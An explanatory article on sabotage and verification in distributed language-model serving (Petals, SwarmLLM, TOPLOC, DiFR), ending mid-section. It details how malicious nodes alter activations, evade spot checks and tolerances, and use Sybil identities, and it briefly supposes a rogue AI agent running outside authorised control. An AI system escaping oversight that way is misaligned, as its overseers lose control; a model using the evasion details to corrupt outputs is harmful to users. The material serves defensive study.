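# Untrusted nodes in distributed language model serving: sabotage, verification and the poisoning of a rogue agent's network

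## How a model is served from strangers' machines, and what a bad node can do

Distributed language model serving means running one large language model, a program that continues text, on many computers, often owned by different people in different countries. This is usually done because the model is too large for one computer. BLOOM, an openly published model from 2022, has 176 billion parameters (numbers set during training) and needs about 352 gigabytes of memory on graphics processors, or GPUs. A gaming GPU has perhaps 8 to 24 gigabytes. Volunteers or paid hosts can pool such GPUs, with each machine, or node, doing part of the work.

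A user who sends a request to such a network depends on machines that nobody vouches for. Any of them can return false numbers, by accident or on purpose, and the user can judge only by how well the reply reads. Researchers have proposed catching or deterring this by repeating the work, comparing short summaries of the model's internal numbers, making cheating unprofitable, or requiring cryptographic proofs. Defenders might also be able to use this weakness against a rogue agent, meaning an AI agent that runs outside anyone's authorised control on hardware it has obtained for itself. If such an agent had to rely on unvetted machines too, defenders could try to feed it false results.

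### One request through a split model

*Petals* (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of the same name, a network that anyone with a GPU can join. A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in an array of numbers and outputs another of the same shape, called an activation. BLOOM, for example, has 70 layers. Each Petals node holds a run of consecutive layers, called a stage, and the ordered set of nodes that a request passes through is called its chain. If each node had an 8-gigabyte GPU, a BLOOM chain would need 44 nodes, or 22 if the nodes stored each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16.

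Suppose a user types "A cat sat". The client, the program on the user's computer, splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks each one up in a table. BLOOM's table has 250,880 rows, one for each token in the model's vocabulary, and each row holds 14,336 numbers. The three tokens here become three rows. The client sends only these rows to the node with the opening layers, which runs those layers and produces three new rows. The next node runs its own layers on the new rows, and so on to the end of the chain. The client then compares the last row that comes back with the table to get a score for every token. It turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token, say "on". The process then repeats with "on" as the new input.

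Serving a model this way is slow, but for someone with one GPU it is faster than keeping the parameters in ordinary memory and swapping them into the GPU as needed. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, ran BLOOM on 14 assorted machines across Europe and North America and got 0.83 tokens per second. Swapping on a single computer would give at most 0.18, even with an infinitely fast GPU.

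The client looks for the chain of nodes with the lowest total time, based on the network delay it measures and the computing speed that each node measures and reports for itself. Nodes also choose which layers to hold, normally the ones the network covers least. Neither step checks that a node computes correctly. A node could presumably overstate its speed to get more traffic, and it could take a particular place in the model by announcing those layers. *An Explorative Study on Distributed Computing Techniques in Training and Inference* (2025) tries to improve this search for a chain, again aiming for the shortest running time.

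### Why one false activation lasts

Layers carry information from one token to another by a mechanism called attention. For every token, a layer computes a key, which later tokens are matched against, and a value, which holds the content to pass on. When the layer reaches token *t*, it compares that token with the keys of all tokens up to *t*, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and forms a weighted sum of the values:

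output for *t* = *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₜ*v*ₜ

The keys and values of past tokens never change, so each node stores them for its own layers instead of recomputing them. For a model the size of GPT-3, the keys and values of one 2,048-token text take up 9.6 gigabytes.

Serving therefore has two phases. In prefill, the model reads all the tokens of the prompt in a single pass, and every node fills its store. In decoding, the model generates one token at a time. Only the newest token's row travels down the chain, about 24 kilobytes for a GPT-3-sized model, and each node looks up the data for earlier tokens in its store.

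Suppose a chain has four nodes, A to D, and B falsifies the second token's row during prefill. C computes a key and a value from the false row and stores them, and D does the same with C's wrong output. If the false value differs from the true one by *δ*, C's result for every later token *t* is off by about *a*₂*δ*, and by more if the false key has also shifted the weights. The error may be tiny where the weight *a*₂ is small, but the false entry stays in the store until the session ends and is used in processing each new token. A still computes correctly, but once the altered numbers have changed a word, it is processing text that the model would not otherwise have produced.

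A false activation during decoding does the same harm from that point on, whereas one in prefill does it before the first word of the reply. The exception is D, the last node in the chain. No node uses D's output, and the client uses only its last row, so falsifying the earlier rows has no effect. D can, however, change the next token directly.

Petals' repair mechanism works well against crashes, but it does not remove the effects of falsified data. The client keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each stage. If a node disappears, the client sends the copy to a replacement, which rebuilds the lost keys and values. If C crashes after B has falsified a row, C's replacement will rebuild the same false keys and values, because the client's copy of C's inputs consists of B's outputs. Dropping B mid-session does not fix the problem either, because C and D still hold what they computed from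 B's numbers. The only sure remedy is to run the prompt again from the start on a different chain.

In the basic design, every stage's output passes through the client, so the client has a full record of which node returned what. In the faster variant, a node sends its output to the client and the next node at once, and those two can compare checksums to make sure they received the same array. This catches a node that sends two different versions, but not one that sends the same false array to both. The client's record alone does not show which stage went wrong, because the client holds under 3% of BLOOM's parameters and cannot redo the layers itself.

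### Networks of whole models

In other networks each node holds an entire model. The client sends the prompt as text and gets finished text back, much as with a commercial service. A bad node can run a smaller model than the one it advertises, add instructions to the prompt, or edit the reply. The client always knows which node produced the answer but has less to examine, because the model's internal numbers stay on the node unless the network's rules require it to share some of them. Fewer people can host a large model this way, since one the size of BLOOM needs several data-centre GPUs, while Petals required only a single GPU with 8 gigabytes of memory.

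### The Petals warning, and what became of the network

*Decentralized platform for running 100B+ language models*, which the developers of Petals wrote before its public launch, warned that malicious peers "may alter their outputs to influence the model outputs". A later Petals README asked people not to process sensitive data on the public network because peers could recover inputs and outputs "or modify them in a malicious way". The suggested remedy was a private network among people the user trusts, which gives up the open membership that was the point of the public one.

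It is unclear whether volunteers still serve that public network. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, lists the last release in September 2023 and the last code change on 7 September 2024. In the year to October 2025, the maintainers merged none of the five proposed changes. The download page for Petals on the Python package index still offers the 2023 version and directs users to the public network, with advertised speeds of up to 6 tokens per second for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. This suggests that the project is dormant, though the existing software can still run without updates.

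The design has outlived it. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (Qu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists among its adopters the open-source project LocalAI and the start-up Nesa, which combines split models with a blockchain. A newer public network, SwarmLLM, was under active development in September 2026. Its developers call it alpha software and report having served a 14-billion-parameter model from three machines on two continents. New installations join the public network automatically. The default speed-ups include a "Parallax scheduler" (a scheduler decides which machine does which work). Traffic between SwarmLLM nodes is encrypted, which keeps out eavesdroppers, but the node that runs a stage must work on readable activations, so it can change them.

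### Four kinds of bad node

A **failed node** malfunctions unintentionally. It crashes, loses its connection, or has a hardware fault that corrupts its results. Nodes that go silent are the easy case, and Petals handles them well. In 2023 Borzunov and colleagues ran a small BLOOM model on four stages and made transfers between stages fail at random. When one transfer in a thousand failed, their method ran at 7.76 steps per second on 1,024-token texts, compared with 0.48 for ordinary serving, which starts again from scratch after each failure. When one in a hundred failed, ordinary serving did not finish within an hour. They claim that Petals is as correct as a model running locally, which seems fair for nodes that go silent. But a node that promptly returns wrong numbers does not trigger Petals' recovery process, and they acknowledge in an appendix on limitations that such nodes may turn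 up.

A **lazy node** is one whose operator wants to be paid without doing the work. It might run a less precise copy of its layers, skip a few of them, or send back plausible noise. Without payment, the motive mostly disappears. Petals had planned "bloom points" for people who lend their GPUs, and SwarmLLM counts credits that don't yet affect the service anyone gets, so neither network currently gives a lazy node's operator much to gain. Where money is involved, defenders have an advantage because they can make cheating unprofitable. Occasional checks backed by a penalty may be enough.

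The same penalty does little against a **saboteur**, which returns false results to do harm and accepts the loss. It may do all of the computation honestly and then alter the result, so it shows none of the lazy node's shortcuts. It can behave perfectly for weeks and then falsify one request that matters. Qu and colleagues note that a malicious participant can add delay as well as alter activations, and to the client the delay looks like a poor connection. Random checks that would catch a habitual cheat can easily miss a node that cheats once. Borzunov and colleagues proposed validators that would send nodes disguised test requests and ban those that answer wrongly, but they acknowledge that some wrong outputs would still get through.

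A **spy** returns correct results but keeps a copy of the data that passes through it, and may be able to reconstruct the prompt from that copy. Checking outputs cannot detect a spy, because its outputs are correct. Defences have to limit what a node can read or who may run one. Much of the security work on split models addresses spying rather than sabotage. SwarmLLM, for instance, has an optional mode in which the user's machine runs the first and last layers, so that no remote node handles readable text. The middle layers still run on strangers' machines, and a saboteur there can alter activations without knowing what the text says.

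One operator can be several of these things, and the client usually cannot tell which, because an array corrupted by a faulty memory chip looks the same as one corrupted deliberately.

### Why honest machines disagree

The obvious way to check a node's work is to run the same stage on a second machine and see whether the results are identical. In 2022 Borzunov and colleagues suggested a similar check, in which nodes would publish a cryptographic hash of their inputs and outputs (a short code that changes completely if a single bit of the data changes), so that anyone with the inputs could check the outputs. Both checks can wrongly flag an honest node, because two honest machines often produce slightly different numbers.

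Computers store fractions and large numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed count of significant digits, and they round after each operation. The order of additions then affects the total. Half precision, a 16-bit format in wide use for language models, keeps eleven binary digits. Between 2,048 and 4,096 it can represent only the even whole numbers. Take the three numbers 2,048, 1 and 1:

- (2,048 + 1) + 1. The exact sum of the first two is 2,049, which the format lacks. It lies halfway between 2,048 and 2,050, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 2,048. Adding the other 1 gives 2,048 again.
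- 2,048 + (1 + 1). The small numbers make 2, and the total is 2,050.

Both machines have followed the rules. In BLOOM, a single number inside a layer can be the sum of 14,336 products. A GPU divides these among many small processors and then combines the partial totals, rather than adding them from left to right. How it divides them depends on the model of the card, the software version and often how many other requests the card is processing, so the same card can produce different results at different times. Most GPUs keep the running totals in 32 bits, which makes the discrepancies much smaller than in the example but does not eliminate them. The 14 machines in the Petals test had five types of card. Petals nodes also compress activations to 8 bits before sending them. A value near the boundary between two steps can be rounded to either one, so a difference in the last digit can become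 a difference of a whole step.

Exact comparison therefore flags honest nodes as bad. Hashes work for the checksum test above, where two parties hold copies of the same transmission, but not when a second machine has redone the computation. Comparing the finished text only partly solves this. A tiny numerical difference usually does not change which token is chosen, but it can when two candidates have almost equal scores. The two replies then differ from that token on, even if both machines always pick the top-scoring token.

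A workable check on recomputed numbers has to accept differences within some tolerance as honest. A saboteur who knows the tolerance can try to do harm with changes that stay within it.

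## The case for repeating the work and comparing answers

A client that distrusts one node can give the same work to several and compare the results. This needs no special hardware or cryptography, works for any model, and handles faulty memory chips as well as sabotage. A vote among three nodes can also supply the right answer immediately, whereas a check that only detects errors leaves the client to start again. The method takes extra computing and fails if most of the voting nodes are bad.

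### What volunteer computing worked out

Projects that use the idle time of strangers' computers faced this problem more than twenty years ago. SETI@home had hundreds of thousands of volunteer machines searching radio-telescope data, and any of them could send back made-up results. Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* models such a project as a coordinator that hands out independent jobs to volunteers. In the model, a fraction *f* of the volunteers are saboteurs, each of whom falsifies any given result with probability *s*.

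With voting, the coordinator keeps handing out each job until a set number of results match. Suppose it requires two matching results, and the saboteurs always cheat and all return the same wrong answer. If 1% of volunteers are saboteurs, voting cuts the share of wrong results from 1% to about 0.03%. If 20% are, it only cuts the share from 20% to about 10%. Sarmenta's companion paper, *Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms for Volunteer Computing Systems*, likewise reports that errors fall exponentially with the number of copies of each job, but that volunteers must do every job at least twice and the method works badly when there are many saboteurs.

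Spot checks take less computation than repeating all the work. The coordinator recomputes a randomly chosen fraction *q* of the results. If a volunteer's result is false, the coordinator discards everything that volunteer has submitted (backtracking) and bars the volunteer from returning (blacklisting). Checking 10% of results makes the project take about 11% longer.

A saboteur then has to decide how often to cheat. If it does *n* jobs, it escapes every check with probability (1 − *qs*)ⁿ, and only in that case do its *sn* false results survive. Cheating very rarely does little damage, and cheating constantly leads to an early ban. The most harmful choice is about 1/*q* false results in total, which all slip through with a probability of roughly 1/*e*, or 37%. This leads to Sarmenta's upper limit on the average share of accepted results that are wrong:

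error rate ≈ (1 / *qne*) × *f* / (1 − *f*)

If *f* and *q* are both 10% and each volunteer does 50 jobs, the limit is about 0.8%. With 500 jobs each, it is 0.08%. These figures assume that the blacklist keeps saboteurs out. If a saboteur can leave after *l* jobs and return under a new name, the limit rises to about *f*/*ql*. With *l* = 10 in the same example, that is 10%, the same as with no checking.

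Sarmenta also combined the two methods by estimating each result's credibility, which is the probability that it is right given how many volunteers agree on it and how many spot checks they have passed. Suppose two independent volunteers each have a 95% chance of being right, and their results match. Either both are right (probability 0.9025) or both are wrong in the same way (at most 0.0025), so the result is at least 99.7% credible. The coordinator keeps handing out a job until its credibility reaches a chosen threshold. In simulations with 200 volunteers, 20% of them saboteurs, reducing the error rate to one in a million took about three times as long as running with no protection. Sarmenta extrapolated that plain voting would take more than 32 times as long.

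Language model serving would lose some of that saving. A science project can discard a volunteer's past results before anyone relies on them, but a chatbot's user will already have read the reply. Sarmenta also assumes that saboteurs cheat at a steady rate, and a saboteur that waits to corrupt a single request would build up credibility like any good node.

### Comparing only similar machines

Volunteer projects also had to deal with honest machines that round differently. *Job replication*, a page in the documentation for the volunteer-computing software BOINC, describes two solutions. A project can accept results that agree within a tolerance if small discrepancies stay small as the program runs, but in physical simulations they typically grow. The project can instead send all copies of a job to machines that produce identical results.

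BOINC's *Homogeneous Redundancy* describes the second option, which is to sort machines into classes whose members return exactly the same numbers for a given program. The software sends all copies of a job to machines in the same class, so the project can require the results to match exactly. In an older version, *Homogeneous redundancy*, a class consisted of machines with the same operating system and processor maker, such as Windows XP and Intel. This sorting doesn't cover graphics processors (GPUs). *Homogeneous App Version* therefore adds a rule that all copies of a job must use the same version of the program, so that the project never compares a GPU's result with a CPU's.

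A language model network could copy this practice, but it would have fewer machines to choose from. The 14 machines in the Petals test had five types of graphics card between them, with four cards each of two types and two each of the other three. That was enough for only two groups of three matching cards, which would have covered two stages. Even matching cards can produce different results, so a client would probably still need some tolerance, but matching would let it set a tighter one.

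### Where to vote in a chain

Suppose 10% of a network's nodes are saboteurs and the client picks a chain of five at random. The chain is clean, meaning that all five nodes are honest, with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. Borzunov and colleagues suggested running the same data through several chains with no nodes in common and comparing the outputs. With three chains, the client gets a correct majority if at least two are clean. Writing *p* for the 59% chance that one chain is clean, the probability is

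3*p*² − 2*p*³ = 63%

So tripling the computing raises the client's chance of getting a correct answer by four percentage points. In the remaining 37% of cases, bad chains can win the vote if the saboteurs collude to return the same false answer. Otherwise, their answers will usually differ, and the client will at least know that something is wrong.

Whole-chain voting does so poorly because one bad node makes a chain's answer wrong even when the other four nodes are good. The client can instead take a vote at every stage. It sends the same activation to three nodes that hold the same layers, takes the majority result, and passes that to the next three. Each stage is then correct with probability 3(0.9²) − 2(0.9³), or 97.2%, and all five are correct with probability 0.972⁵, or 87%. Both methods use the same amount of computing, since each runs a stage 15 times.

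The gap widens for longer chains, such as the 22-node chain for the 8-bit version of BLOOM:

| Method | 5 stages | 22 stages |
|---|---|---|
| One chain, no checking | 59% | 10% |
| Three whole chains, one vote at the end | 63% | 3% |
| Three nodes at every stage, a vote at each | 87% | 54% |

At 22 stages, voting on whole chains is worse than not voting, because most chains contain a saboteur and colluding saboteurs win most of the votes.

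With stage-by-stage voting, later nodes also receive only the winning activation, so a false one that loses the vote never enters their stores of keys and values. But the voting slows generation, because the client has to wait for the slower nodes at every stage for every new token.

All these percentages assume that saboteurs are spread at random throughout the model. In Petals they may not be, because nodes choose which layers to hold. In a network of 100 nodes, with 20 at each of five stages, an operator with ten bad nodes could put them all at one stage, where they would make up half the nodes. The client would then get the right answer from a vote of three 50% of the time, the same as from a single unchecked chain. A network that uses voting should therefore assign the layers itself, at random.

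### What spot checks let through

Borzunov and colleagues proposed validators for Petals that would play the same role as Sarmenta's coordinator, sending disguised test requests and banning nodes that fail. The disguise matters because a saboteur could otherwise answer the validators honestly and cheat everyone else. The validators would also award points for lending a GPU, and could take them back from a node that failed a test. The Petals developers did not test these validators, but each would need only one GPU, because a single stage fits on one and a validator could load the model one stage at a time.

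Suppose validators check a fraction *q* of a node's results and never make a mistake. Each false result then has a probability *q* of exposing the saboteur, so a saboteur will return 1/*q* false results on average, including the one that exposes it. At *q* = 2%, that is 50 false results. Cheating less often delays exposure but does not change this average. A node that always cheats will last for about 50 results, and one that cheats once in a thousand will last for about 50,000.

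The threat of a ban may deter a lazy node that stands to gain only 50 skipped computations, but a saboteur may need only one false result, which has a 98% chance of getting through. To catch a single false result half the time, validators would have to recompute half of all results, which would lose most of the computation saved over voting.

Disguising the tests is hard because nodes in the middle of a chain receive activations rather than text, so a validator must produce activations that look as if they came from a real conversation. Its network address and the timing of its tests must not reveal it either. Checking real requests afterwards avoids the problem. In the basic Petals design, the client could pick one exchange at random from its record and ask another node to redo it. The original node can't change its behaviour for the check, because the client picks the exchange after the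 node has answered. This leaves the user with somewhat less privacy, since the activations go to another stranger's machine.

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2022), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, tried such after-the-fact checks on a related task, training one model on 16 machines. At each step, every machine publishes hashes of its results before a shared random draw decides who checks whom. If a checker reports that a result is false, the other machines recompute it and ban either the checker or the machine it accused, depending on which was wrong. A saboteur therefore cannot get honest machines banned by accusing them. In one experiment, seven machines behaved well for 1,000 steps and then attacked on every step. The honest machines usually banned all seven within 150 steps. One checker per step was enough to stop every attack except one in which the attackers kept their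 false values within the normal spread. Stopping that attack took two checkers per step, which used an eighth of the computing.

The result is encouraging for spot checks, even with almost half the machines hostile, but sabotage is easier to recover from in training than in serving. The model recovered once the attackers were gone, whereas a user may already have acted on a false reply. The rule for settling accusations also requires honest machines to reproduce one another's numbers exactly, because it compares hashes.

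### Comparing nodes that run whole models

When each node holds an entire model, the client has to compare finished answers, which two honest nodes may word differently. *Trust, but Verify* (Yuan, Campoy and colleagues, 2025) compares their meanings instead. It studies Gaia, a network whose nodes form groups, some with more than 1,000 members. All the nodes in a group are supposed to use the same model and reference documents. A separate program turns each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. A node whose answers lie far from those of its group is probably using a different model or different documents.

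In the first test, three nodes ran different models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B), and each answered 20 factual questions 25 times. The distances between the models' average answers were 32 to 65 times the scatter within one model's answers. In a second test, two nodes ran the same model, one with Wikipedia's page on Paris and the other with its page on London. The average distance was 0.086, about 12 times the scatter.

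These ratios may overstate how easy the models are to tell apart. In the paper's formulas, the distance adds up differences over all 1,536 numbers, while the scatter is an average per number. Multiplying the scatter by the square root of 1,536, or about 39, puts both on the same scale. The scatter is then 0.17 to 0.24, compared with average distances between models of 0.16 to 0.31. Averaging 25 answers probably separates the models, but the ratios do not show that a validator could separate them with one answer.

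In the design Yuan and colleagues propose for Gaia, validators send every node random questions throughout a 12-hour period, then flag nodes that are slow, return errors or give outlying answers. A flagged node may lose its rewards or be suspended for several periods, and a malicious one may lose its deposit. This seems reasonable for catching a lazy operator who has swapped in a smaller model. But the researchers configured all the nodes in their experiments, and none tried to avoid detection. A saboteur could run the correct model, answer every test question properly and alter only the replies on one subject.

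Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025), in *Fortytwo*, compare answers for quality instead of sameness. In their network, also called Fortytwo, nodes run different models, and each node both answers the question and judges the other nodes' answers. It looks at random pairs, picks the better answer in each, and writes 50 to 100 tokens explaining why. The network combines these judgements with a version of the Bradley–Terry model, a method for ranking players from the results of their matches. Each answer *i* gets a quality score *π*ᵢ, and the chance that a judge prefers it to answer *j* is

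*π*ᵢ / (*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ)

An answer with a score of 3 should therefore beat one with a score of 1 in three comparisons out of four. The network computes the scores that best fit all the judgements, giving more weight to judges with a good record. After each round, a node's reputation becomes *α* times its old reputation plus (1 − *α*) times its accuracy in that round.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Larin and colleagues report 85.90% accuracy, against 68.69% for a simple majority vote among the same models. That is a large gain, though the figures are the company's own. Each node also has to make 3*N* comparisons, where *N* is presumably the number of nodes, so ten nodes would make 300 comparisons and write 15,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single question.

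Peer ranking should filter out visibly poor answers from any kind of bad node. It may not stop a well-written answer with one false detail, since the judges can rely only on their own knowledge. Reputation also responds slowly to a single lapse. If *α* were 0.9, a node with a perfect record that got everything wrong in one round would keep 90% of its reputation.

### One operator with many names

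Every vote described so far counts nodes, but a client sees only names on a network. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) pointed out that one party can present itself under many names, now known as Sybil identities. A client that asks what appear to be three nodes for independent answers may therefore be asking the same saboteur three times, and the saboteur needs to do the computation only once.

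Registering extra names undermines the earlier arithmetic. If an attacker has ten names alongside 90 honest nodes, it controls 10% of the network, and a five-stage chain with voting at each stage gives the right answer 87% of the time. If the attacker registers 80 more names, it controls half the network. Each vote is then right only half the time, and the whole chain only 3% of the time. Blacklisting also becomes less effective, because a banned saboteur can return under another name.

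Douceur showed that there is no complete solution unless some trusted authority vouches for identities. Without one, the only direct evidence that two names belong to different parties is that together they can do something one party could not, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit. He proved four limits on this approach:

- An attacker with *ρ* times the resources of the weakest acceptable participant can pass as *ρ* participants.
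- If the tests take place at different times, an attacker can create any number of identities, because it can use the same machine for one test after another.
- If accepted members can vouch for newcomers and *q* vouchers are enough, an attacker that has *q* identities can add as many more as it likes.
- If honest members don't coordinate their tests, even a weak attacker can get in several times. With 90 honest members and ten vouchers needed, it can win over a different group of ten each time and obtain nine identities.

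Avoiding all this would require participants with nearly equal resources and tests that the whole network runs at the same moment. Douceur considered both unrealistic in a large system. Participants in a network of gaming cards and data-centre GPUs don't have nearly equal resources.

The usual reply is that a defence only has to make an attack expensive, not impossible. Fortytwo makes newcomers answer test questions in each field they claim to know, and the computing this takes is meant to discourage anyone from registering many names. But unless the tests run simultaneously, Douceur's second limit applies, and an attacker with one good GPU can qualify many names one after another. Deposits work better here because the same money cannot back two identities at once. They still favour rich attackers, and a saboteur may be willing to lose the money.

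Another approach is to look for identities that vote together. *Defeating Colluding Nodes in Desktop Grid Computing Platforms* proposes classifying each machine as malicious or not from a statistical model of its voting behaviour. Identities that repeatedly back one another against the majority should stand out, but a saboteur that uses its identities together only once leaves no such pattern.

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* proposes a more promising heuristic, in which a newcomer must prove that it has done honest work over many consecutive steps before its results count. If several identities try to join at once, each needs its own computing power throughout that period. Gorbunov and colleagues argue that an attacker's influence is then proportional to its computing power, not to the number of identities it creates. In the example above, an attacker would need about as much computing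 power as the 90 honest nodes combined to get half the votes, which is a serious obstacle for an individual but not for a large company or a state.

This rule suits training because every machine has work at every step. A serving network has quiet hours, when so few requests arrive that one GPU could answer for dozens of false names. To keep the rule effective, the network would have to keep every node busy at the same time, sending dummy requests when there were too few real ones, and someone would have to pay for the computing.

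## The case for checking fingerprints of activations

A vote among nodes fails once one operator controls most of the voters. Rerunning the model on a machine the client trusts avoids that problem, because one honest checker is enough however many identities an attacker has registered. But the check has to take less computation than repeating all the work, and it has to allow for rounding differences between honest machines.

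In one family of schemes, each node sends its reply with a fingerprint, a short summary of its activations that stays nearly the same despite the rounding differences that occur in honest computation. A checker with its own copy of the model later runs it on the same text and compares the resulting activations with the fingerprint.

### How TOPLOC makes a fingerprint

Prime Intellect, a company that pools GPUs from contributors around the world, released *TOPLOC* (2025), a software library for making and checking such fingerprints. It uses locality-sensitive hashing, which, unlike ordinary cryptographic hashing, lets a checker see that two sets of data are close.

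TOPLOC summarises the output of the model's last layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, that layer produces 4,096 numbers per token. The node divides the tokens it generates into groups of 32, so each group has 131,072 numbers. For each group, the node does the following:

1. It picks out the 128 largest numbers and notes their positions in the group.
2. It divides the positions by some number (the modulus) and keeps the remainders, choosing a modulus that gives every position a different remainder.
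3. It finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 pairs of remainder and value.
4. It sends the modulus and the polynomial's coefficients.

The scheme uses the largest numbers because rounding affects them least in proportion to their size. Most rounding error comes from the running totals inside a layer, so a small result can have as large an error as a big one. An error of 0.01 is 0.05% of 20 but 50% of 0.02. The positions of the largest numbers are also fairly stable under rounding, which may swap the 128th largest with the 129th but is unlikely to push out the top few. But a different model or prompt tends to put the large numbers in different positions.

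### A small example

Suppose a node keeps only three numbers: 5 at position 3, 2 at position 8 and 6 at position 14. Dividing the positions by 11 leaves remainders of 3, 8 and 3, so positions 3 and 14 collide. Dividing by 7 leaves 3, 1 and 0, so none of them collide.

The node now needs a polynomial *P*(*x*) = *ax*² + *bx* + *c* with *P*(3) = 5, *P*(1) = 2 and *P*(0) = 6. The arithmetic is modulo 7, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 7.

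- *P*(0) = 6 gives *c* = 6.
- *P*(1) = 2 gives *a* + *b* + 6 = 2, so *a* + *b* = 3 (because −4 and 3 are the same modulo 7).
- *P*(3) = 5 gives 9*a* + 3*b* + 6 = 5, so 2*a* + 3*b* = 6.

The solution is *a* = 3 and *b* = 0, and the polynomial is 3*x*² + 6. The node sends the modulus 7 and the coefficients 3, 0 and 6.

The checker reruns the model and finds its own three largest numbers. Suppose they are 5, 2 and 5, at the same positions as before. The polynomial gives 5, 2 and 6, so the third value is off by 1, which could be due to rounding. If the checker's third number is at position 9 instead, dividing 9 by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, and the polynomial gives 18, or 4 modulo 7. The node never stored a value for position 9, so that 4 is meaningless and will probably not match the checker's number.

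The checker has to put its own positions into the polynomial to see whether the values are close. Comparing coefficients wouldn't show this. If the node's last value had been 5 instead of 6, its polynomial would have been 5*x*² + 6*x* + 5, with every coefficient different.

### The full scheme

The real scheme has 128 points instead of three, and a much larger modulus. In the library's example, every fingerprint starts with 65,497, a prime just small enough to fit in two bytes.

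The checker also compares the two parts of each value. A computer stores a floating-point number as a power of two (the exponent) and a multiplier between 1 and 2 (the mantissa), so 5 is 1.25 × 2². The checker counts how many exponents match and calculates the mean and median difference between the mantissas. It rejects the reply if too few exponents match or the mantissas differ too much. The library's example tests this by multiplying every activation by 1.01. All the exponents still match, and the mantissas differ by 1 to 2 steps on average, about what a 1% change should produce in a format with 128 steps between 1 and 2.

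The fingerprint is small. The modulus takes two bytes and each of the 128 coefficients takes two more:

2 + 128 × 2 = 258 bytes per 32 tokens

Sending the raw activations instead of a fingerprint would take 131,072 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, about a thousand times as much. A 500-token reply needs 16 fingerprints, or about 4 kilobytes in total.

### Why checking is faster than generating

A node that generates 500 tokens has to run the model about 500 times, because each token depends on the one before. The checker has the whole text, so it can read the prompt and the reply in one pass, called a prefill. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, say that prefill often processes 3 to 5 times as many tokens per second as decoding, which generates tokens one at a time. Prime Intellect advertises checks up to 100 times faster than the original generation. Both figures may be right, because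 the speedup depends on how many users the generating GPU serves at once. A GPU that generates for one user spends most of its time reading parameters from memory. A busy service shares each read among many users, so checking its output saves much less time.

If checking a reply takes a quarter of the computing needed to generate it, checking every reply adds 25% to the computing, and checking one in ten adds 2.5%. Having three nodes do the same work adds 200%. The check may also be quick enough for the client to wait for it before showing the reply, so a false answer that failed the check would never reach the user.

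Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) have already used TOPLOC to verify work done on strangers' machines. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it gets. Anyone could contribute a machine to generate the attempts.

### How well TOPLOC works

The TOPLOC paper reports that, in tests, the method detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision. It never flagged an honest run, even when the node and the checker used different types of GPU or did the calculations in a different order. The precision result matters most for catching lazy nodes, which can save money by storing each parameter in fewer bits (quantization).

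Karvonen and colleagues dispute this, saying that TOPLOC uses one threshold for all models and so fails to detect small deviations such as quantization. Their own tests suggest that the threshold is at fault, not the fingerprint. When they trained a separate classifier for each model on TOPLOC's measurements, the classifiers detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from relatively few tokens. A network that adopts TOPLOC should therefore probably set separate thresholds for each model.

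### Token-DiFR: checking the words themselves

Karvonen and colleagues propose two methods, both named after "divergence from reference". One of them, Token-DiFR, checks the tokens in the reply, so it needs no fingerprint.

A model usually picks its next token partly at random. Many serving programs do this by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total:

total for token *i* = *score*ᵢ + *T* × *noise*ᵢ

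The temperature, *T*, controls how much the noise matters. The noise comes from a random-number generator, which always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, or seed. If the client sets the seed, the node has almost no freedom to choose the token.

Suppose the text so far is "A cat sat" and the model gives "on" a score of 3.0 and "down" a score of 2.5. At a temperature of 1, with noise of 0.1 for "on" and 0.9 for "down", the totals are 3.1 and 3.4, so an honest node should return "down". If a node returns "on" instead, its divergence is 0.3, the difference between the two totals. Rounding rarely changes the choice, so most divergences from honest nodes are zero or very small.

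The checker calculates the divergence at each token using the text the node returned, so one honest mismatch doesn't spoil the comparison of every later token. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the top-scoring token, and produced 80 different replies. In their own tests, an honest node and the checker typically matched exactly on more than 98% of tokens.

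Bad nodes also get most tokens right. Nodes running a 4-bit copy of the model returned the expected token 92% or 93% of the time. The checker therefore has to average the divergence over many tokens, capping extreme values so that a few of them don't dominate.

### Activation-DiFR: a different fingerprint

Activation-DiFR compares activations, which show small differences even when both machines pick the same token. It uses all of the activations, unlike TOPLOC, which keeps only the largest. The node and the checker use a shared seed to generate the same random weights, then multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. They repeat this with a few other sets of weights, and the totals form the fingerprint.

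For instance, suppose the activations are 4, 1, 2 and 3 and one set of weights is 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The total is 1. If rounding turns the 4 into 4.02, the total becomes 1.01. If a different model produces 3, 2, 2 and 3, the total is 0. A change can cancel out in one total but is unlikely to cancel out in several. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that random mixing of this kind roughly preserves the distance between two long lists of numbers, even when the summaries are much shorter than the lists.

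This fingerprint is smaller than TOPLOC's for the same accuracy. In tests on three models, it needed 25% to 75% less data to detect nodes that stored their keys and values in 8 bits.

### How many tokens each method needs

Karvonen and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They generated up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts, first with honest setups on two types of GPU and then with deliberate faults. They measured how well the scores separated faulty batches of tokens from honest ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

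The table shows the smallest batch tested that scored at least 0.99 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. The scores use the stricter version of the measure, which allows the checker to flag at most 1% of honest batches by mistake.

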